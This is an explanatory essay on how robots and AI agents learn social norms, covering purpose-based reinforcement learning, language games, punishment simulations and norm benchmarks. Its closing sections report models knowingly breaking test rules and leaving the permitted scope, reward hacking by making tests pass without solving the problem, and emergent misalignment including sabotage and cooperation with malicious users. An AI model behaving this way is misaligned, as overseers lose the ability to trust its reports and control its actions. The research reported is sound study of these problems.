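Each purpose has a utility function that assigns numbers to outcomes, and the purpose consists of the outcomes whose utility isn't zero. Utility is positive for outcomes the user wants and negative for those the user wants the robot to avoid. A mission gets its utilities from the corresponding purpose through a function that matches the robot's outcomes with the user's. The alignment problem is to get this match right. Users and robots have different senses, so nobody can directly compare what they perceive. Baldassarre and colleagues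 therefore call a desire aligned with a purpose when both correspond to the same states of the world.

Suppose a user's purpose is for the robot to keep out of people's private things, but the robot has acquired the mission of not opening bags. In a hall containing only a handbag, both require the handbag to stay closed. In an office, the purpose covers the handbag, a rucksack and Anna's desk drawer, while the mission covers the handbag, the rucksack and a bag of coffee beans. The robot will open the drawer and refuse to make coffee. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the robot in the hall, so it is hard to check in any single setting whether a robot has learned a purpose meant to apply in all of them.

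Baldassarre and colleagues list three ways to align a robot's desire with a purpose. The designer can build the alignment in, but only for purposes known beforehand. The user can show the robot examples of the desired result, and the robot infers the rest. This works better for sorting fruit than for staying out of forbidden rooms, because obeying a prohibition produces little that can be shown as an example. Finally, the user and the robot can share a way of representing purposes, and natural language may be the only existing example. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that the user and the robot may still link the same words to different things, as with "private" in the office.

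### A night-time visit

An invented scenario in the paper shows how a user would add a prohibition. A robot has a need for energy and a social need, which a smiling person satisfies. People smile at it during the day but are asleep at night, and the robot learns this difference by itself. The user then gives it the purpose of visiting people by day, and each such visit earns an extra point. The robot still visits people at night because nothing in the purpose counts against it, so the user adds a purpose to avoid, "do not visit human during night time", with a utility of −10.

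Until the user adds this penalty, a night-time visit gives the robot no reward, like any other activity that brings no smile. The robot can learn that sleeping people don't smile, but not that they would object to being woken. If it were also curious, it would have a reason to visit anyway.

The scenario doesn't show that the penalty works, because Baldassarre and colleagues deliberately keep the robot's behaviour the same before and after, to make the change in the numbers easy to follow. In the final trial, the robot visits a sleeping person, which lowers its score by 10, and recharges at night, as the user wanted, which adds 1. Its total for the mission is −9. Adding scores in this way is what let eleven coffees outweigh a shove. The framework also allows a strict order, in which the robot has to satisfy its safety and ethical desires before any others influence what it does. That seems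 the better choice for a rule about bedrooms.

The formal treatment also doesn't cover rules such as staying out of a forbidden room. For simplicity, Baldassarre and colleagues define objectives as states for the robot to reach, and leave out those that concern keeping something as it is or how a process unfolds. Suppose the shortest way to the kitchen leads through the forbidden room. A robot that takes it ends up in the kitchen with the cup it was supposed to fetch, just as the user wanted, but breaks the rule on the way. To rule out that route, the robot would have to check every state it passes through, not only the last.

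### Blue cubes and green cubes

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) reports what it describes as the first demonstration that a purpose can help such a robot. Like the framework, this work was part of a European project. According to ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots*, the project was to run until September 2026 and include demonstrations in farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail.

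The robot was a simulated arm in the middle of a table, with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes around it. The user spoke a purpose, either "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green. One program turned the speech into text and another listed the objects in view. A small language model then used the purpose and the list to pick out the relevant objects. The arm started its explorations near one of these objects, and it received two new rewards in addition to its curiosity reward, with equal weight. One was for being within 15 centimetres of the object and the other was for lifting it at least 5 centimetres. The curiosity reward measured novelty by how much several predictors disagreed about what would happen next.

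After the robot had explored, the researchers tested it on 24 goals it had not known about, each given as a picture. Six were arm postures. The other 18 consisted of one reaching, four pushing and four pick-and-place goals for each of the blue and green cubes. The researchers compared the robot with two others that explored without a purpose, including one that also started near objects and received rewards for changing its surroundings.

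The robot with a purpose did better on goals that involved the cube relevant to that purpose, and somewhat worse on those that involved the other cube. It learned to put the relevant cube in a box, which the other robots had not begun to learn. It was rewarded only for getting close to the cube and lifting it, so it learned to use the box through free exploration. All the robots did about equally well on postures.

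The evidence is thin, with three training runs per condition and nine for one of the comparison robots. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the starting position and the two extra rewards. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a robot with limited time that practises more with one cube has less time for the other.

A purpose of this kind is still far from a prohibition. Suppose novelty can earn the robot up to 1 point. Holding a familiar blue cube might earn 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1, and playing with an unfamiliar red cube 0.9. The robot prefers the blue cube, but if the blue cube falls off the table, it will turn to the red one. That is fine if the red cube is merely irrelevant. But if the red cube belonged to Anna, the robot would have to leave it alone even when it had nothing else to do. Cartoni and colleagues didn't test prohibitions, but they could do so with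 the same equipment by subtracting points for approaching certain objects.

The restriction came from a sentence that the user spoke and a language model interpreted, rather than from the robot's own experience. For blue cubes, the model only had to match a colour with a list. To apply "stay out of people's private things", it would have to judge whether a bag on a chair is private, and a list of visible objects doesn't include who owns them or whether the owner would mind. The model might guess sensibly from what people have written about bags. In that case, the robot's understanding of the rule would come from text, and its exploration would only have taught it how to open a bag.

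## Groups of agents that form conventions and punish violations

A robot with a single teacher can't tell a norm from that teacher's wishes, because nobody else is there to agree or object. Most robot studies still pair one learner with one teacher. Researchers who study groups of agents have asked how a group forms conventions without a leader, and what changes when its members can punish one another. They have used physical robots mostly to study how conventions form, while the best-known work on punishment uses simulated agents.

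### Robots that agree on words

In the 1990s Luc Steels and his colleagues began having robots play language games, scripted exchanges in which two agents try to communicate about a scene they both see. In the guessing game that Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, describes, the speaker picks an object and says a word for it, and the hearer points to the object it takes the speaker to mean. The speaker then confirms the guess or points to the right object. Agents have no access to each other's memories. Each keeps a private list of links between words and meanings, and each link has a score k. With a constant step δ, the update rule is:

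- After a success, k ← k + δ for the link each agent used, and k ← k − δ for its competitors.
- After a failure, k ← k − δ for the link each agent used.

The speaker's competitors are its other words for the same meaning, and the hearer's are its other meanings for the same word.

*A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) gives an example with two small humanoid robots and some coloured toy monsters. One robot wants to refer to the green monster but has no word for it, so it invents "fusemo". Its partner doesn't know the word, so the speaker points, and the partner links "fusemo" to the green it sees. One camera records this green as (7, 246, 9) and the other as (5, 243, 2). The robots never exchange these numbers and share only the word.

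Suppose new links start at 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The partner later meets a third robot that calls green "bodana", and stores that word at 0.5 too. When its turn to speak comes, it happens to choose "fusemo", and the hearer points to the right monster. "Fusemo" rises to 0.6 and "bodana" falls to 0.4, so the robot will say "fusemo" again. If the hearer had pointed to the wrong monster, "fusemo" would have fallen to 0.4 and the robot would have switched to "bodana". A word that slightly more agents know succeeds slightly more often, which leads still more agents to use it. According to Steels, in *Evolving grounded communication for robots* (2003), this feedback makes one word displace the others.

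Steels's largest test was the Talking Heads experiment. Software agents travelled over the internet between installations, where they took turns using pairs of movable cameras as bodies. The cameras faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. In three months the agents played almost half a million games, invented thousands of words and settled on a stable core of 300. Their human owners could also teach them words, so the agents didn't create the vocabulary entirely on their own.

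In *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, Loetzsch (2014) found that the usual learning models scaled poorly and couldn't handle what humanoid robots perceive of real objects, which are harder to tell apart than flat shapes on a whiteboard. He proposed a more flexible model.

The shared words are conventions but not norms. When researchers write that agents "punish" a word, they mean that an agent lowers the word's score. A robot that overhears two others saying "bodana" has no reason to object. Speaker and hearer share a goal, so neither gains by breaking the convention, whereas someone who takes Anna's mug gets to have a coffee. The designers also wrote the rules of the game, including the turn-taking and the pointing, and Steels lists the origin of such games among the unsolved problems.

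### A pointless taboo that helps

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) simulates a world in which breaking a rule benefits the agent that breaks it in the short run. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent.

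An agent has good reason to avoid the poison. If it eats a berry every ten steps, then with the study's discount factor of 0.99, eating a poisonous berry gains it 4 points but loses it about 11, discounted to the moment of eating. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries, and any of them could be the cause.

Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see this itself. The mark makes it profitable to punish:

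| Agent hit by the beam | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Points for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The researchers compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official declared which acts were unlawful and ordinary citizens did the enforcing.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on a poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on the poisonous berry alone, they did, and the group eventually earned more than it did without a taboo, even after losses from punishment. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. When training was divided into ten periods, this advantage was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth,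 and it remained significant in the fourth and fifth after correction for ten comparisons.

They attribute this to practice at punishing. Agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on. Compliance doesn't transfer like this, because an agent has to learn separately which colours to avoid. But it learns to avoid each colour faster when the others punish well, because the penalty comes soon after it eats the berry and is easier to connect with it.

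Several results fit this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not significant. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object, those trained with both taboos were quicker to shoot a marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. In the team's earlier preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, while those with two didn't. The second taboo also tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

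These results don't separate the effect of practice from the other effects of having a second taboo. One test would be to train agents to punish violations of the harmless taboo alone, then replace it with the useful one and see whether they learn to obey faster than untrained agents do. The practice explanation also doesn't require the second rule to be pointless. A second useful rule should provide the same practice and be beneficial in itself.

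The empty room resembles the case of the mug whose owner is out. Agents avoided taboo berries there although nobody was present to punish them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because during training an agent that ate a taboo berry stayed marked until another agent punished it. Eating one unseen could therefore still lead to punishment later.

These agents also hold others to the rules, which none of the robots described earlier did. But unlike the three-year-olds who corrected the puppet Max, they were rewarded for it, with 15 points each time. Köster and colleagues, who also decided which berries would leave a mark, acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and a large reward for enforcing them, so their simulation can't explain where either comes from.

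Experiments with people suggest that advice can turn into a rule as it is passed on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed on information about an act that was merely inadvisable, such as eating poisonous berries. By the fourth generation, participants thought the act was forbidden and punishable. Teachers had increasingly left out the facts and passed on only the instruction ("Don't eat the purple berries!"), and learners tended to interpret a bare instruction as a rule.

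### Learning what the group disapproves of

In a related design, agents learn from one another's punishments what the group disapproves of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave every agent a public record of each occasion when one agent could have zapped another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval, much as Tan and colleagues' program sometimes treated silence as approval.

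From this record, each agent trains a classifier that estimates p, the probability that the group would punish what it is looking at. The agent then receives an extra reward for punishing as the group does:

- +α if it zaps when p is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps when p is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap

In the main experiments β was twice α, so that a mistaken punishment cost more than a correct one earned.

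One of the two test games again involves berries, which agents can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best with a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries, and the other half from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent does better if others do the planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, which makes it easy to spot agents that aren't planting. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

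Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm but no classifier, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. Groups with the classifier earned more in both games. In the berry game, their most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. Their advantage came from whom they zapped rather than from less zapping. They zapped each other about as often as the comparison groups did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game.

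Agents with the full public record of sanctions did best. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did worse, but still better than agents without a classifier. An office robot would learn more if it heard about every scolding in the building and not only its own. People may learn how to punish in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether someone who watches others punish picks up general rules and applies them to new offences.

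The researchers had to stop the classifier from learning after a fixed number of steps. When it went on learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then declined. One possible reason, which they couldn't confirm, is that once everybody obeys, the record contains no more violations and the network loses its ability to recognize them. This is the familiar problem that a learner can't observe a prohibition when everyone obeys it. Freezing the classifier avoids the problem, but an office robot with a frozen classifier couldn't adapt if people in the office began objecting to different things.

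Storing norms as explicit rules might avoid the forgetting. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents, without punishment. The rules survived as new agents replaced old ones, and groups converged on shared rules even when they started with none. So a group can learn the content of its norms without sanctions. But the designers made these agents comply with whatever rules they inferred, so the experiments don't show why an agent with a choice would comply. Avoiding sanctions is one possible reason.

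All these simulated agents move around and see their surroundings, but they have no physical bodies. Being zapped changes a number without causing physical harm. Offenders also change colour, whereas a household robot that finds Anna's mug missing can't tell at a glance who took it. Steels's robots worked with real cameras and objects but couldn't punish anyone. A modest experiment could combine physical robots with punishment. One robot would watch a person scold another robot for taking a mug, and the researchers would see whether it then left mugs alone and whether it objected when a third robot took one.

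### Language models that settle on a name

Populations of language models can form conventions much as Steels's robots did. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

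The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all from 2023 and 2024. Every group settled on one letter, and all but those using the oldest model did so within 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

Steels had to program the rule for changing a word's score, but the language models behaved as if they had a simple rule of this kind without being given one. In tests of Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

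The groups also favoured particular letters, even when single agents didn't. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time with no history and 48.7% after one round, neither of which differs reliably from chance, but 56.3% after two rounds. The imbalance shows after repeated failure, when an agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Since agents tend to repeat choices that succeed, a small imbalance can decide what the whole group does.

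A developer who tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore find it neutral and still end up with a biased group. The choice of letter doesn't matter, but Ashery and colleagues point out that the same process could affect conventions about gender or race, which they have not yet tested. The agents in each group were all copies of one model, so they shared its quirks. A mixed group might be less biased, or biased in a different way.

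### When the group settles on the wrong thing

Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and from then on the group punishes anyone who plants red or green. Köster and colleagues' agents punished those who ate a harmless berry, just as they punished those who ate a poisonous one. In both simulations, agents enforce a rule because others do or because they are rewarded for it, regardless of whether the rule is any good.

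In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a group's convention. Ashery and colleagues tested this with language models by letting groups agree on one of two letters, then adding agents that always used the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the weaker of the two letters abandoned it without any dissenters.

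The figures are hard to compare across models, because the Llama 3 agents had only the last three rounds in their prompts and the others had five. Such short histories also mean that a convention doesn't get stronger the longer it lasts, because an agent's prompt contains the same history after five rounds of agreement as after five thousand.

Making a convention easy for dissenters to overturn helps when the convention is bad, but it is dangerous when the dissenters are harmful, for instance if an attacker controls them. Punishing dissenters would probably make a convention harder to overturn in both cases. In the naming game, the dissenter and its partner both lose 50 points for a mismatch, and no other agent punishes the dissenter. In a group that enforces planting blue berries, other agents zap the first one to plant a red berry and earn a reward for doing so. Neither team tested how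 many committed dissenters it would take to overturn a rule that the group enforces through punishment.

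## What large models know about norms, and what they do

Köster and colleagues' agents knew nothing about a taboo until other agents punished them for breaking it. Large models learn from text that describes in great detail what people do, expect and resent, but nobody has ever corrected them physically, for example by taking back a mug. They still know a great deal about norms, which suggests that a learner doesn't need a body and a teacher to find out about them. Most of the models' difficulties arise when they have to act.

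### Predicting the average rating

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings that 555 Americans gave to social scenarios in 2023. The scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations. Each participant rated 50 of them on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating of every scenario and compared each model's typical error with how far each participant's ratings were from the average.

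GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant came closer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 98% of the participants. Part of the models' advantage came from answering in decimals, which participants couldn't do. With their estimates rounded to whole numbers, the four models still beat between 96.0% and 99.6% of participants.

The comparison favours the models in another way, because they predicted an average while people gave their own opinion. Suppose half the participants rate kissing at the movies 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so every participant is off by 3 points, including those who know exactly how opinion divides. A model that answers 5 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of a shared standard, which is only partly true. *Large language models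 outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up by the same group, makes the objection less important. In that study, 320 people also estimated averages, and six models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers even though they were estimating what a whole population thinks.

The models also tend to make the same mistakes. All four in the 2025 study rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, though the word sounds negative. Three of the four rated reading in church as far less acceptable than people did, perhaps because they treated it as reading alone while people thought of hymns and prayers. Across all scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

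Combining models' answers helps less when the models share errors. If four equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.5, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half if their errors were independent. The follow-up found the same pattern. Combining several models' estimates helped little, combining people's helped a great deal, and combining estimates from both worked best.

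Models can also make large errors even when their ratings correlate strongly with human ratings. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), predictions by two older models correlated highly with the moral judgments of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models rated good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

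Strimling and colleagues conclude that their results challenge strong versions of the theory that cultural competence requires bodily experience. The results show that a learner can know about norms without being corrected in person. But the people who wrote the training text had bodies, and many of them had been corrected in person. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the idea that a language model is a distilled form of crowdsourcing. On this view, a model can skip the interaction only because many people went through it first and wrote about it. This would also explain why models are particularly good at averages.

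### Ninety societies

A robot in somebody's home needs to know how that household differs from the average. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested how well models estimate differences between societies, rather than between households. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, and four models estimated each society's average ratings.

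The models greatly underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in matters they find vulgar. When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were close to those they gave for the United States. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly.

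About 70% of the people in the survey's convenience samples were students, which may explain some of the mismatch. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when Eriksson and colleagues asked it specifically about students and compared its answers with students' ratings. They can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Either way, models seem to learn what is usual from text much better than they learn the exceptions.

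### Norms that no text contains

A newcomer can make up for this by watching the locals. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same, using 48 arbitrary norms that were unlikely to appear as norms in a model's training text. One was to write "brimble" instead of "because".

Two agents that know the norm discuss difficult exam questions, and a newcomer that doesn't know it tries to join in. The newcomer sometimes only observes and sometimes takes part. If its message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning. If not, they reply only "No response," which doesn't tell the newcomer what it did wrong. The newcomer is a small model that scores much better with the others' help, so it benefits from learning the norm.

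A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions largely failed to pick up the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a second component that edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. One version of this component imitates the other agents' messages. Other versions first write down a rule, compare accepted messages with refused ones, or estimate what the other agents believe and expect. The component helped considerably, but the results varied a lot with the kind of norm and the model behind the component.

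Next, the researchers gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but individual agents also used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The component produced a rule requiring all four. In general, the versions that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. Those that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

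Copying all four marks is a reasonable strategy as long as including them has no drawback, because a message with all four always gets an answer. But a newcomer that always includes all four never finds out which one matters. To learn that, it would have to leave out one mark at a time and accept being ignored now and then, just as a robot that relies on disapproval has to break a norm to discover it.

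Children copy pointless actions too, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. They told the newcomer and its component about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every version, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used for the component, both fell by more than half.

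The word limit alone may explain some of the drop, because it also leaves less room for reasoning about the exam question. The experiment also tests only what models pick up from the examples in front of them. Long training changed the networks of Köster's agents, but nobody has trained this newcomer on its refusals. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about putting a language model into an office and expecting it to absorb the local rules, because it might well learn to hum like Ben as well as to leave Anna's mug alone.

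### An errand with an unspoken rule

A large model already knows most everyday norms, so a fairer test of its conduct uses those norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks. A model sees the scene from a first-person viewpoint, receives an ordinary goal and a list of available actions, and plans what to do. It can reach every goal with or without breaking a norm. For example, to get to a bin on the other side of the road, it can use the crosswalk or walk straight across. The instruction mentions only the bin, so the scene tests whether the model follows the norm without being prompted.

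GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%, so they followed the norm in less than a third of the trials where they reached the goal. A broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules" raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule itself in the instruction raised it to 63.8%.

The task most like the mug example takes place in a friend's house, where the agent is thirsty and shouldn't touch other people's things without permission. Unprompted, the planners followed this rule in 56% of trials, and both followed it and got a drink in 34%. When told the rule, they followed it in every trial but got a drink in only 59%. A robot can comply perfectly by never touching anything, as Tan and colleagues' tests also showed.

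In other tasks, unprompted compliance was close to zero. When looking for a ball, the planners stayed out of a friend's bedroom in only 0.7% of trials, compared with 71.3% once told the rule. They never put the mop back after cleaning the floor and never washed the dishes after eating.

The last two results are harder to interpret because both norms require an extra step after the goal, and a run ended as soon as the planner marked its task complete. A person told only to eat some bread might also leave the plate on the table, so it would help to know how often people comply in the same scenes. The bedroom result doesn't have this problem, because the planner breaks that norm before it reaches its goal.

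### Noticing that a norm applies

Zhao and colleagues then gave one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help with the same scenes. The table shows the percentage of trials in which it succeeded.

| Help in addition to the goal | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
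| Relevant facts about the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The facts were statements such as that a marked crossing was visible. They raised compliance almost as much as the rule did, although most of them stated no norm. The planner must therefore have already learned most of these rules, but it failed to recognize from the scene that a norm applied.

This conclusion needs some care, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was about. A kitchen contains hundreds of things they could have mentioned, so mentioning the running tap already helps the planner identify what matters. Some descriptions give even more help. The one for the bedroom task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open, which is nearly the rule itself.

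A better test would mention the running tap among thirty other facts. The planner's problem would be detecting the tap if compliance stayed high, and recognising that the tap matters if compliance fell back. No experiment has done exactly this, but two come close.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, removed vision and described each scene in a short text listing several objects, for instance a calculator, a pen, a notebook, one clean mug and two dirty ones. Someone who is serving drinks says, "Hand me the mug." They mean the clean one, because the norm is to serve drinks in clean mugs. If they were washing up, they would mean a dirty one. Twelve models chose the expected object in 44% of scenes on average, although the text contained every relevant fact. When the researchers added a list of the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1's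 score rose from 59.6% to 99.6%.

So seeing is only part of the difficulty. But people didn't agree very well on these scenes either. Depending on the norm, 31% to 65% of their answers named only the expected object, and many others named it along with something else. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous request, and the list of norms may have helped partly by showing which reading the researchers wanted. Most of the models were also small or old.

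*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests judgments about norms using real first-person video. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the viewer has to weigh helping against staying safe. For each of the 1,853 questions, respondents choose the most appropriate next action from five options and the best justification from another five. The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to judgments about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

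The gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without the video. The models date from early 2025 and earlier, and a model's written reasoning doesn't fully reveal what produced its answer. In a comparison directly relevant to the running tap, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0% when it received a detailed written description of each scene instead of the video. Another model had written these descriptions without focusing on any particular norm. Describing a scene in words evidently doesn't help much unless the description includes the details relevant to the norm.

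Supplying norms may help only when they match the situation, which would explain why the studies' results seem to conflict. In NormAct, five norms retrieved from a database of more than 150,000 entries hardly changed compliance, and nobody checked whether they fitted the scene. In EgoNormia, five worked examples from similar situations raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. Abrams and colleagues' short list always included the norm that applied. But to retrieve a matching norm, a system first has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, so retrieval leaves much of the problem unsolved.

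A model that recognises a norm can still fail to reconcile it with its goal. For example, a planner that recognises it must not interrupt a conversation still has to find somebody else to ask for directions. An automatic classifier sorted the failures in NormAct by cause. As the instructions became more explicit, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of trials, but failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

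NormAct uses only synthetic scenes and has models choose among predefined actions, so it doesn't test whether a robot could carry those actions out. Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may detect more norms. The size of the gap between reaching the goal and following the norm will probably become outdated sooner than the method, which keeps the scene and goal the same and changes only the information given to the planner.

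### Training a model to notice

If noticing the relevant norm is the bottleneck, a developer could train that skill directly. Zhao and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, NormPredictor, on generated first-person images paired with short texts about the relevant evidence and the norm it pointed to. In the test scenes, NormPredictor took the image and the goal as input and wrote a hint for the planner, Gemini 3 Pro. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. With its hints, the planner's compliance rose from 21.6% to 50.2%, and the share of trials in which the planner both complied and reached the goal rose from 19.5% to 46.0%.

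The researchers also withheld the image from NormPredictor, so it had to guess the norm from the goal. Compliance still rose to 36.7%, about half of the improvement seen with the image. But the planner reached its goal in only 31.6% of trials, and it both complied and reached its goal in 15.8%, less often than with no hint. Apparently, hints that ignore the scene make a planner more cautious without helping it find an acceptable way to do the job, as hints based on the scene do.

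NormPredictor learned from captions. It never acted in a scene, and no owner objected to its behavior. The worked examples in EgoNormia didn't involve acting or objections from an owner either. These improvements therefore don't show that a body or a caregiver contributes anything that text and pictures can't.

Researchers could use NormAct's simulator to test whether interaction teaches large models something about norms that written descriptions leave out. They could let one model act in some of the scenes, have simulated residents object when it takes their things or walks into their rooms, and train it on those objections. They would train a second model on written accounts of the same episodes. They would then test both on types of task that neither model's training had included, because a model trained on 50 bedroom scenes may only have learned about bedrooms. If the model that had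 acted complied with the norms more often, that would be the first good evidence that interaction has this effect.

### Rules that models know and break

When a model breaks a rule written in its instructions, the cause can't be that it failed to notice the rule. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such violations in tests of models' hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating when the model left the permitted scope of the test or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automatic monitor searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

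Every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that certain actions were a concern because the rules prohibited them, then took them. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but treated its violations as acceptable exceptions. Both resemble the children at the tea party, who could recognise a norm without following it.

Both models evidently knew the rules they broke, so something other than ignorance must have caused the cheating. Training is a plausible cause, because reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks can reward a model for passing a test by any means. The Decoder also reported AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

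A model that stopped cheating on such tests would not necessarily leave a mug alone during an errand, because a hacking test creates a different incentive from an office kitchen where nothing seems to be at stake.

### When one bad habit spreads

Training a model to do one thing can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The training data contained nothing about people, politics or power. Yet the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to users with everyday problems. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

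In a control experiment's training examples, the assistant supplied equally flawed code, but at the request of a user who said it was for a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost none of the broad misconduct. As in Rakoczy and colleagues' experiments with the puppet Max, whether the act was wrong depended only on the context.

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, found the same effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the automatic tests pass without solving the problem. It then began to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that such cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as readily, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. They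 call this technique inoculation prompting.

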